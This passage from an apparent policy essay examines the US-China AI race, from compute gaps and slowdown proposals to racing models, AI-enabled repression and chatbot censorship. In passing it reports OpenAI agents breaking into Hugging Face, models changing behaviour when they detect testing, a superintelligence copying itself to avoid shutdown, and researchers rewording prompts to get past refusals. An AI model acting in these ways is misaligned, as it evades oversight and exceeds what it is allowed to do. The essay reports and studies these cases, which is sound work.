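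Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, IFP calculates that a 16-fold compute advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a lead close to the gap that others have measured. On this account, compute controls work, but distillation undoes about half of their effect. The evidence on distillation is thin, however.

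Judging by the same numbers, a 24-month lead would be hard to achieve. A sixteen-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. If that rate held, a 24-month lead would require about 170 times as much compute, even with distillation stopped completely. A 12-month lead therefore looks attainable, at least in theory. Anthropic expects the additional 12 months to come from AI that speeds up AI research, which would let the side with more compute improve faster and faster.

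### How far behind is China?

| Estimate | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open models | About 4 months | The best open-weight models with the best closed ones |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months | Performance on cyber tasks |
| Epoch AI, Chinese models | About 7 months on average | Chinese models with the US frontier, by public release date |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | His own judgement of US and Chinese models |
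| IFP | About 13 months | The lead that compute alone should give, without distillation |
| Anthropic's goal | 12 to 24 months | The lead it wants by 2028 |

The table's two figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measure different things. Open-weight models come from many countries, so an American company that releases a strong one can narrow the gap between open and closed models even if Chinese laboratories make no progress. The figure for open models also excludes Chinese laboratories' closed models, which now seem to include some of their best work.

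The measured gap also depends on the task. Cyber tasks rely heavily on coding, the skill that Chinese laboratories seem to have copied most, and the gap in coding may differ from the gap in biology or robotics. A model trained on another model's answers may also do better on familiar tests than on unfamiliar work, in which case benchmarks understate how far China is behind.

Release dates understate the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. To account for this, ChinaTalk's author adds a personal estimate of about two months to Epoch's seven.

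All such measurements are also retrospective, because researchers know how long China took to match an American model only once it has done so. When a US laboratory makes a sudden jump, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, nobody can yet say how many months it adds to the US lead. Seven to nine months is a reasonable guess for the lead, but it could be off by several months in either direction.

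### What would an extra year cost?

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their models safer. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that democracies agree on limits to the pace of development, and that governments then seek an agreement with autocracies. Until then, the case for democratic leadership had mostly been a case for speed. Under this proposal, democracies could use their lead to give themselves more time for safety work.

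American laboratories could delay models from reaching a dangerous level by 12 months, either by stopping for a year or by working at half speed for two years. If Chinese laboratories keep their usual pace, either choice shortens the American lead by 12 months. The last column of the table assumes instead that China loses six months of progress because it has fewer new American models to copy.

| US lead at the start | China keeps its pace | China loses six months of progress |
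|---|---|---|
| 4 months | China 8 months ahead | China 2 months ahead |
| 12 months | Level | US 6 months ahead |
| 24 months | US 12 months ahead | US 18 months ahead |

With the seven-month American lead that Epoch measured, China would end up five months ahead in the middle column and one month behind in the last. Whether America can take an extra year and stay ahead therefore depends almost entirely on how much of China's progress is copied. Six months is probably near the upper limit of how much an American slowdown would delay China, because Chinese laboratories could keep learning from existing models.

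In a passage that Bauschard quotes and criticises, Amodei says that a Chinese lead would pose grave danger and argues that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead. But slowing down by a year or two would use up the whole 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028, and the present lead is less than a year. His numbers work only if China slows down as well, either through an agreement or because it lacks models to copy.

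According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), President Trump rejected the call, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times described the call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Neither response makes an early agreement likely.

ChinaTalk gives a more optimistic view of slowing down alone. If American laboratories developed models as fast as ever but released them six months later, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer for something to copy, and the real gap might stay the same or widen. The delay would give testers more time, but it would not do what Amodei wants, which is to slow the development of dangerous capabilities inside the laboratories.

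Parrack argues that the real American advantage is compute, rather than a lead measured in months. A country with nine times as many chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so it could slow down now and speed up later if China got too close. This is the best reason to think that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, and it makes the chip controls more important. The argument would fail if the controls collapsed during the slowdown, or if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs apart.

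The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, thinks a year or two of slower development is far too little. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than any lead the United States has. The group therefore favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, it would have research resume as slowly as possible without losing to China, so the US lead would still limit how much development could slow.

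Less ambitious safety measures do far less to reduce the American lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that current proposals for safety rules would take up perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of American companies' compute, which hardly affects a tenfold advantage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rules out a general pause because authoritarian states "must not" build AI first, but he proposes legal speed limits on AI that builds its successors. Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Six weeks is a small part of the lead over China, but the delay matters more in Anthropic's competition with Google, which released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

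### Anthropic's interest in the argument

Anthropic would profit from the policies in its paper. Chip controls hold back Chinese competitors that undercut its prices, action against distillation protects its product, and government support for American AI exports could bring it customers. The Indian Express notes in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that the company is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors will pay more for a company whose technology might determine the future of nations. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, while others point to its Pentagon contract.

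A company can profit from a true claim, so its motive is a reason to check the argument, not to reject it. Chipmakers that want to sell to China have the opposite interest, and that doesn't make them wrong either. Some people with no AI models to sell accept important parts of the case. Lifland's group wants a pause that would hurt Anthropic, but also plans to avoid losing a race that China refuses to stop. Bauschard rejects much of Amodei's reasoning but agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. Amodei has also called for giving government the power to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's.

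The evidence for this case deserves more suspicion than its logic. Several outsiders have estimated the compute gap between America and China from chip production, company plans and court cases. But the numbers of fraudulent accounts and copied exchanges come largely from Anthropic, as does the claim that its defences have stopped most of the copying. Those figures affect estimates of how far China would slow down if America did. Anthropic and OpenAI could let independent researchers examine the account records, with customers' data removed, and test how much a model trained on the copied answers improves.

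## What do critics of that case argue?

Critics attack the premises of the case for a democratic lead in AI. Hardly anyone who writes about AI policy argues that autocracies should lead instead, and even the Chinese government does not claim that role in public. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, China's president, Xi Jinping (2026), told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". Chinese officials deny that any group of countries has a right to lead. Some Western researchers think that talk of a race is helping to create one. Others think the winner's nationality would hardly matter, because nobody could control the AI it had built. A few people also doubt that liberal governments can restrain their own companies.

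### China's official position

China's official texts start from the claim that AI belongs to everyone. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by Xinhua, calls it an international public good. From the same claim, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the foreign ministry published in October 2023, concludes that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposes exclusive groups that keep others from doing so. The phrase "social system" is important because it rules out regime type as a reason to deny a country chips.

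In a July 2026 speech, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. American export controls are the obvious target. He also called for a larger role for the United Nations (UN) and warned that AI should not erode different countries' cultures. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and announced that a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had opened in Shanghai. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes the conference as a crucial venue for Beijing to pitch an alternative model of AI development.

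The strongest version of this position applies the democratic standard to the people who invoke it. American voters, courts and reporters can hold American laboratories to account, at least to some extent, but Nigerians and Indonesians would have to live with the results of an American lead without being able to vote on it. Amodei's coalition of democracies would share the benefits with countries that joined, but its founders would set the conditions. Every government would at least have a seat in a UN body.

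Developing countries make similar demands without prompting from China. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, notes that the African Union insisted in 2022 that Africans write their own AI policies and accountability rules. He analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found that these bodies increasingly want the same things, such as data protection and decisions that people can contest. In his view, Western governments miss this because they see only two players. But agreement on transparency doesn't settle who may train the most dangerous models, or who could stop them.

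The main weakness of China's position is that equality between governments does not make their citizens equal. A Chinese citizen who dislikes the Party's AI policy gains nothing from China's seat at the UN. China also stretches the definition of national security when that suits it, as the Manus case and the travel limits on AI researchers suggest.

Chinese officials do talk about losing control of AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, collects their statements. In 2023, for example, China's UN ambassador said that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI wants an international halt to superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for hopeful quotations. Its list also includes scientists who speak only for themselves.

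When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, he also wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". China's foreign ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupt global governance, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. That refusal is weak evidence of whether China would slow down on equal terms, since Amodei had also asked it to accept second place. Slowing down isn't a taboo idea in China. The Party's main newspaper, People's Daily (2026), printed an interview in which Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, said it would be better to slow down a little and make AI safe than to rush.

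### Whom do people in other countries trust?

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. It interviewed more than 28,000 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and surveyed Americans separately. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the EU, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China.

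Nine of the 25 countries surveyed belong to the EU, which inflates its score, and Pew did not survey people in China. The interviews also took place more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the American figure may have changed since. Still, this evidence doesn't show that either superpower speaks for the rest of the world, although the United States comes closer. The EU, the regulator that people trusted most, has no leading AI laboratory, so public trust in a regulator does not depend on a lead in AI development. Advocates of a democratic lead tend to conflate the two.

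### Is talk of a race creating one?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length from *The most dangerous fiction*, an article by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. Many of the people who tell that story gain from lighter regulation or new investment. He sees the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work, as mainly between American companies.

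Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors have since traced how technology companies spread the story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on that research, finds it in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used it in an essay against safety regulation, writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended trying to reach AGI first through a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

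If these critics are right, claiming that there is an AI race can create one. American politicians say that China is racing, so they loosen the rules at home and cut off China's access to chips. Chinese officials see this as an attempt at domination and fund their own chips and models. The American politicians then cite this spending as proof that China was racing.

Good evidence supports the American half of the loop. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents senators of both parties saying at a hearing that the United States must beat China, while Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In September 2026, a group of Democrats wanted Congress to postpone its recess and pass AI safeguards. House Speaker Mike Johnson answered that rushing rules into law would lose the race to China, CBS News reports.

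The Chinese half is harder to judge. In June 2026, People's Daily Online's *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility* accused American companies and politicians of "fabricating false narratives" about Chinese AI. That shows resentment, but not a decision to race. The Communist Party's policy debates are secret, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out, so scholars have to infer its intentions from speeches and revised rules. The lack of public talk about a race is therefore weak evidence that nobody in Beijing thinks that way.

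China's actions support the "fiction" claim less well than its speeches do. *The three main doctrines* cites the Bank of China's plan to invest 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) and a warning to Chinese AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu, a leading Chinese laboratory, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He has the impression that Chinese companies now expect AGI but not superintelligence. If so, they are competing for something valuable, but not for the decisive victory that American advocates fear.

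Ó hÉigeartaigh seems right about how the story began and who benefits from it, but only partly right about the present. A Chinese laboratory that doesn't seek world domination can still affect American choices if it follows closely enough for American companies to cite it whenever someone proposes a rule.

Talk of an AI race could also raise the risk of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) starts from the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain decisive power. A government that believed this and saw itself falling behind would have a reason to act before it was too late, perhaps by attacking data centres or through a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win. The paper also gives reasons to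 doubt this argument. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and nuclear powers rarely attack each other over research.

This is a problem for Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a democratic lead, which promises that kind of military advantage. The more convincingly Americans describe what a lead would bring them, the more reason China has to prevent it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, denied that the two countries were already in such a race. Rendall and colleagues still think that China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence, so they want the United States to work on safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking China.

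### A model of racing

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and three quantities decide what happens:

- Capability (*c*) is how good a team is at building AI. The scale is such that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as one extra unit of capability.
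- Safety (*s*) runs from 0, for no precautions, to 1, for complete precautions. Being careful slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Enmity (*e*) is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. With enmity of 0, it doesn't care who wins. With enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

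Some real people express enmity close to 1. Senator Ted Cruz said in September 2026 that if there are going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote the same month that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be no less serious than Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Many Chinese readers applauded him.

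Now take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage Δ (delta). Once the leader has chosen a safety level *s*, the other team can do one of two things:

1. It can stay behind. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the trailing team values that success at 1 − *e*, so it expects *s*(1 − *e*).
2. It can overtake. To make up the gap, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI then works with about that probability, so it expects almost *s* − Δ.

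Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as Δ/*e* before the other team has a reason to overtake. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*, as Armstrong and colleagues also find.

With a lead of 0.25 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.5 and the chance of disaster drops to 50 per cent. Doubling the lead while enmity stays at 1 has the same effect.

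| Leader's advantage | Safety if enmity is 1 | Safety if enmity is 0.5 | Safety if enmity is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

In the model, a larger lead leaves more room for caution, as advocates of a democratic lead argue, but enmity reduces that room, as their critics argue. One policy can increase both. Suppose chip controls double the American lead from 0.25 to 0.5, but also anger China enough to raise enmity from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety would stay at 0.5. Widening the lead helps only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does.

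The lead in the formula is also the gap to the nearest rival of any nationality. For an American laboratory, that rival is usually another American company, so the advocates need a law that makes American companies act as one team. Without that law, a lead over China would do little to make these companies more cautious, unless they mind losing to each other much less than losing to China.

More teams make the race more dangerous. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the formulas give an average chance of disaster of 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. Lowering enmity to 0.5 reduces the figure for two teams to 42 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also adds to the danger. At enmity 1, two teams that knew no one's capability, including their own, would face a 50 per cent chance of disaster, compared with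 67 per cent if they knew everyone's. The published rankings that show how close the competitors are may therefore do some harm.

The model leaves out a great deal. In it, every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and teams know either everything about a rival's capability or nothing. The race jumps to its end, so teams cannot build trust or catch up along the way. Governments in the model cannot impose rules on the teams. Enmity also stays the same whatever the leader does, although the chip example suggests it would change.

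The formula is also optimistic because it gives the safest of the possible stable outcomes. With a lead of 0.25 and enmity of 0.5, any safety level between 0.25 and 0.5 is stable as long as the second team stays just behind, because the leader would lose by being more careful and the follower has no reason to gamble. Lower enmity makes caution possible, but the teams might still need an agreement to reach the safest outcome.

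### Would the builder's nationality matter?

In the model, a team that goes slowly enough can make its AI completely safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at MIRI, deny that anyone can do this with present methods. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow an AI through training instead of designing it, and so cannot choose its goals. They say a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would take resources that people need to live and would be clever enough to stop anyone from correcting it, so humanity would get no second attempt. In their view, a superintelligence would kill everyone whether the United States or China built it.

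Rendall and colleagues defend a less certain version of this view. They write that training rewards a model for what it does, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so developers don't know why it behaves well. Testing helps less than it used to, because advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. People also couldn't simply switch off a superintelligence, because it could copy itself across the internet or persuade someone to leave it running. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 per cent or higher.

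James Fearon, a political scientist, has asked how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. That is fair, but it doesn't establish how likely this threat is. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

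Whether the builder's nationality matters depends less on the size of the danger than on how much a careful builder could reduce it. If the chance of losing control is 90 per cent whoever builds the system, the builder's politics matter only in the remaining 10 per cent of cases, and preventing anyone from building it is far more urgent than winning. But if a careful builder faces a 20 per cent chance and a careless one 60 per cent, it matters a great deal who builds it first. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the first scenario, while most advocates of a democratic lead assume something like the second. Neither side can test its view on a superintelligence, because no superintelligence exists.

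Which country controls AI also matters before anyone builds a superintelligence, because a government could use weaker AI, which does what its owners want, to watch its citizens or attack another country's power grid. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this and still reject the race to superintelligence, since a lead in useful weaker systems doesn't justify building one they believe would kill everybody.

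Their argument would be more politically persuasive if Chinese leaders shared its premise, and some signs suggest they might. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could produce goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

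### Can strong states restrain companies better?

The remaining argument is that companies can resist a liberal government more easily, as they did when phone calls shortened the American review of new models. If a laboratory were about to release something catastrophic, a government that could close the laboratory overnight would be useful.

China has shown that it can act quickly against a large company. In November 2020, regulators stopped Ant Group, the financial affiliate of the internet company Alibaba, from listing its shares days before what would have been the largest share sale in history. Officials later ordered it to end all its financial activities except electronic payments, according to 360info. It is hard to imagine an American regulator doing this to a company of that size so quickly.

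The example also shows a drawback of state control. Regulators acted less than two weeks after Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, had publicly criticised them. They may have been worried about risky lending, Ma's criticism, or both, and no independent court or opposition party could make them explain. AI researchers who had seen this would hesitate to tell officials that a state-approved model was dangerous.

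Democracies can also give officials the power to stop a company. Congress passed a law that lets the US Food and Drug Administration keep a new medicine off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective. American officials lack the same power over AI models because Congress has not passed such a law for AI. That is a serious failure, but voters and legislators can correct it.

A strong state can also make a company move faster. The government that stopped Ant could just as easily order a laboratory to skip its tests to catch up with the Americans, and the laboratory could not sue to block the order.

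## Does AI strengthen authoritarian rule?

AI probably helps autocratic governments contain protest. The best evidence comes from China, where facial-recognition systems bought by local police seem to have reduced unrest. More radically, AI could replace the soldiers, police and officials who can refuse a ruler's orders. No government has done that yet, so the argument for this possibility is mostly theoretical.

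### Why rulers need people who obey

A government needs people to patrol the streets, read intercepted messages and, in the worst case, fire on crowds. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways this dependence restrains a government. Its security forces can refuse particular orders. They can also overthrow a government that mistreats them or the communities they come from, or stand aside while others do so.

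AI could make dictators less vulnerable to uprisings and to soldiers who refuse orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a hypothetical dictator who crushes uprisings with an army and police force of drones and robots, designed to follow orders with total loyalty. A conscript might refuse to shoot into a crowd that included a cousin, but family ties would not stop a drone from firing.

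Political scientists use the term "ruling coalition" for the people a ruler cannot do without, such as generals and party bosses. According to research reviewed in *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), autocrats must keep these elites content while repressing everyone else, and they often use parliaments and parties to do it.

A simplified version of selectorate theory, a standard model of how rulers keep power, shows what AI could change. Suppose a state collects 100 units of revenue, 100 people are candidates for its top positions, and the ruler needs the support of 40 of them.

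1. A rival offers to share all the revenue among 40 supporters of his own, which is 2.5 units each.
2. A person who defects to the rival has only a 40 per cent chance of being among those 40, so defecting is worth 1 unit on average.
3. The ruler must therefore pay each supporter at least 1 unit. That costs 40 units and leaves 60 to spend freely.

Now suppose automated police and soldiers cut the number of supporters needed to 10. The rival can offer 10 units each, but a defector's chance of a place falls to 10 per cent, so defecting is still worth 1 unit. The ruler pays 10 units instead of 40. The 30 people no longer needed lose their pay and their power to object.

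In the model, those 30 people cannot fight back. The model also leaves out a new danger to the ruler, which is that anyone who can redirect the machines might take power alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that automated armies could make coups more likely, through hidden backdoors, secret instructions from insiders or cyberattacks. A successful cyberattack could give the attacker control of the ruler's army. Automation would therefore protect a ruler better from crowds and mutinies than from a few engineers with access to the machines.

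### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether much simpler AI helps an autocracy keep control. They combined three sets of Chinese records:

- **Unrest:** 9,267 events from 2014 to 2020, taken from a database that extracts events from news reports. About a quarter were protests. The rest were demands, for example for aid or new leaders, and threats, such as threats of a boycott.
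- **Purchases:** almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including about 28,000 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies.
- **Companies:** the software releases of 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and 176 export deals.

Police bought more AI and more high-resolution cameras after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits went into desk jobs. This suggests the software was already replacing some patrol officers.

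A booming city might have both more unrest and a richer police force, so the link between unrest and AI purchases might not be causal. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to address this. When unrest breaks out elsewhere in China, local rain or thunder affects whether people protest locally too. A statistical procedure picked the best predictors of local unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations with unrest elsewhere. Police also bought more AI after unrest that the weather had helped to cause, and this estimate was larger than the one that didn't use weather, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

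Measuring whether the AI worked was harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look as if it caused unrest. The researchers instead asked whether weather that favours unrest produced less of it where police already owned more AI. With every quantity in standard deviations from its average, their main estimate was:

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × (police AI already owned)

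In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92. With one standard deviation more AI, it raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had built up both AI and cameras, but cameras alone did not suppress unrest.

AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect on unrest, so the result does not simply reflect modern or well-run local government. But police AI was not distributed at random, and prefectures that bought more of it may also have become stricter in other ways. The estimate is imprecise, and in two of the four versions it only approaches the usual standard of statistical significance. Censorship of news reports could also distort the unrest data, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of events.

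The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of its first police contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest, a company had released about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About five of them were for commercial customers. Companies with such contracts also became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. Companies without contracts did not seem to do worse as a result.

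Beraja and colleagues tested whether any government contract would have had the same effect by comparing companies with police contracts to companies in places with similar unrest whose first contract came from another agency. The companies with police contracts still released about 10 more products. When the researchers adjusted for company size and contract value, the gap shrank to four and was no longer statistically significant. That adjustment may be too strict, since police spending helps companies partly through valuable contracts. In a version of the analysis that used weather to predict the unrest, a gap of about four remained significant.

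Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, because police pay for better AI, which then helps them in their work. They do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

### From facial recognition to frontier models

The findings on innovation probably apply less to frontier models than the findings on control do. Facial-recognition companies benefit from police data, and one contract in Heilongjiang province required a system covering at least 30 million people. Frontier language models learn largely from text and computer code, and their developers are mainly short of compute, which a police database does not provide. The study also counted new software products, most of them small advances, and could not show whether the growth in facial recognition took talent and money from other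 kinds of AI.

Frontier models could extend the control of protest by reading messages, summarising files and flagging suspects. They might take over the desk jobs that the police were filling. But a facial-recognition system relies on officers to make arrests, and an officer it alerts can still choose not to act. *AI-tocracy* therefore supports the claim that AI makes human enforcers more effective, though it does not test what happens when a ruler no longer needs them.

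### Six systems in six countries

Sania and colleagues compared six systems used by democracies and autocracies for surveillance, predictive policing or information control. They chose systems that credibly used AI, came from different kinds of regime and had enough public documentation in English. They followed each system through ten stages, from the first idea to current use, and looked for features that enable authoritarian practices such as coercion, weak accountability and punishment before any offence.

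| System | Where and for what | Regime type | What investigators reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States: cameras that read licence plates | Liberal democracy until 2025 | Police must log a reason for each search, but often enter vague ones |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom: 13 police forces look for suspects | Electoral democracy | Operators have wide discretion over what use is proportionate |
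| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam: detection of welfare fraud | Liberal democracy | In testing, it wrongly flagged non-Dutch citizens more often |
| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza: recommends military targets | Electoral democracy | Analysts spent about 20 seconds checking a target; the army says they verify targets against the law |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China: combines police and personal data | Closed autocracy | Officials used it to pick out Uyghurs for detention |
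| Sfera | Moscow: payment by face recognition on the metro | Electoral autocracy | Police detained 141 people it had identified for taking part in protests |

Pooled databases, legal exemptions for police and checks that exist mostly on paper appeared in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations. Central control makes some systems dangerous because few people can veto their use. Flock's network, by contrast, covers more than 6,000 American cities and has many private owners, so it is hard to say who is responsible for misuse.

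Six cases can show that these features exist in democracies, but not how common they are or that regime type makes little difference. Because the researchers needed well-documented systems, their selection may favour controversial ones. They also left the features that restrain such systems for later work, and they warn against generalising from so small a group. Counting shared features can also hide differences in their consequences. A vague search log is a weakness in the American system, but it is not comparable to mass detention in Xinjiang.

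One difference does suggest that regime type matters. SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam's system, is the only one of the six that officials formally dismantled. They did so after audits found bias and a trial showed that it performed worse than the existing method, and they had published evidence against it themselves. Democratic oversight should produce this kind of outcome, though this is only one case.

The Xinjiang system also shows that mass repression does not need advanced AI. Its cameras used sophisticated computer vision, but according to investigators, the system selected people for detention using simple rules. The authorities needed data and officials willing to act on it, so replacing those officials with AI would change more than using AI to improve the rules.

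### What a ruler cannot learn from a frightened public

An autocrat who punishes criticism hears less of it, and may not discover that a policy is failing. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) explains that machine learning seems to solve this problem by showing rulers what people think without the risks of letting them speak or vote.

A model trained on what frightened people write will learn what they think is safe to write. If farmers praise a failed harvest policy online because complaining is dangerous, the model's output will indicate that farmers are happy. Officials will continue the policy and treat the few remaining complaints as lies. The next model will then be trained on even more misleading data. Farrell and colleagues, quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*, conclude that AI can seriously undermine autocracies by reinforcing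 their fantasies.

Democracies also train AI on biased data, and Farrell and colleagues worry that disinformation is damaging the ways democratic voters express themselves. But a democratic government can still learn from an election that it is unpopular, whatever its software predicts.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical paper that is not about AI, describes a similar trap. Repression makes a dictator safer now but raises the stakes for him later. He therefore starts to value loyalty over competence in the people around him, and his decisions get worse. AI that made repression easier could worsen the trap. A competent AI adviser with no ambition to rule might help him escape it, provided that its developers dared to let it deliver bad news.

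Bad decisions do not necessarily bring down a regime, however. The same paper cites Mao's Great Leap Forward as a disastrous policy that the government survived. A deluded autocracy may be more dangerous to its citizens and neighbours and still last as long. The information problem also affects some uses of AI much less than others. Facial recognition can identify people at a protest whether or not they are honest about their opinions, so AI may help a ruler catch opponents even if it gives him a false picture of why they protest.

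### Censorship in language models

Chatbots give governments a new way to shape what the public learns. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) used the six official languages of the United Nations to ask 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures. They looked for hard censorship, meaning refusals, error messages and canned denials, and for soft censorship, in which the answer omits or plays down important facts. They found censorship in models from every region, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience. A model usually showed only one of the two forms.

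Chinese developers now have a reason to make chatbots leave out facts rather than refuse to answer, because the national testing standard that took effect after this study limits how often a chatbot may refuse permitted political questions. Users may not notice a missing fact as they would a refusal.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 for censorship by asking it in Mandarin to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics (360 general themes and 286 particular events) and comparing the answers with those on 20 harmless topics. The sensitive prompts described each topic as a social issue "in China", while the harmless ones didn't mention the country, so the wording could explain part of any difference. In some cases DeepSeek's service returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk".

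A filter on the company's servers could produce such a message without any censorship in the model itself. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers avoid that filter, but not what the model learned in training. *R1dacted* (2025) therefore concentrates on "local" censorship in DeepSeek-R1. It used a language model to write 30 questions that an ordinary user might ask about each sensitive topic, and an automatic classifier to mark each answer as censored or not. This method lets researchers test many topics quickly, but a yes-or-no label can easily miss censorship in a fluent answer that leaves out the main point.

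*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tests whether models' safeguards survive a change of language or wording. One set contains 144 requests about authoritarian politics in English, Chinese and French, which the researchers also reword to try to get round refusals. The French versions help them interpret differences between English and Chinese. If a model behaves differently only in Chinese, the cause is probably specific to Chinese, but if it also behaves differently in French, its safeguards may simply work differently outside English.

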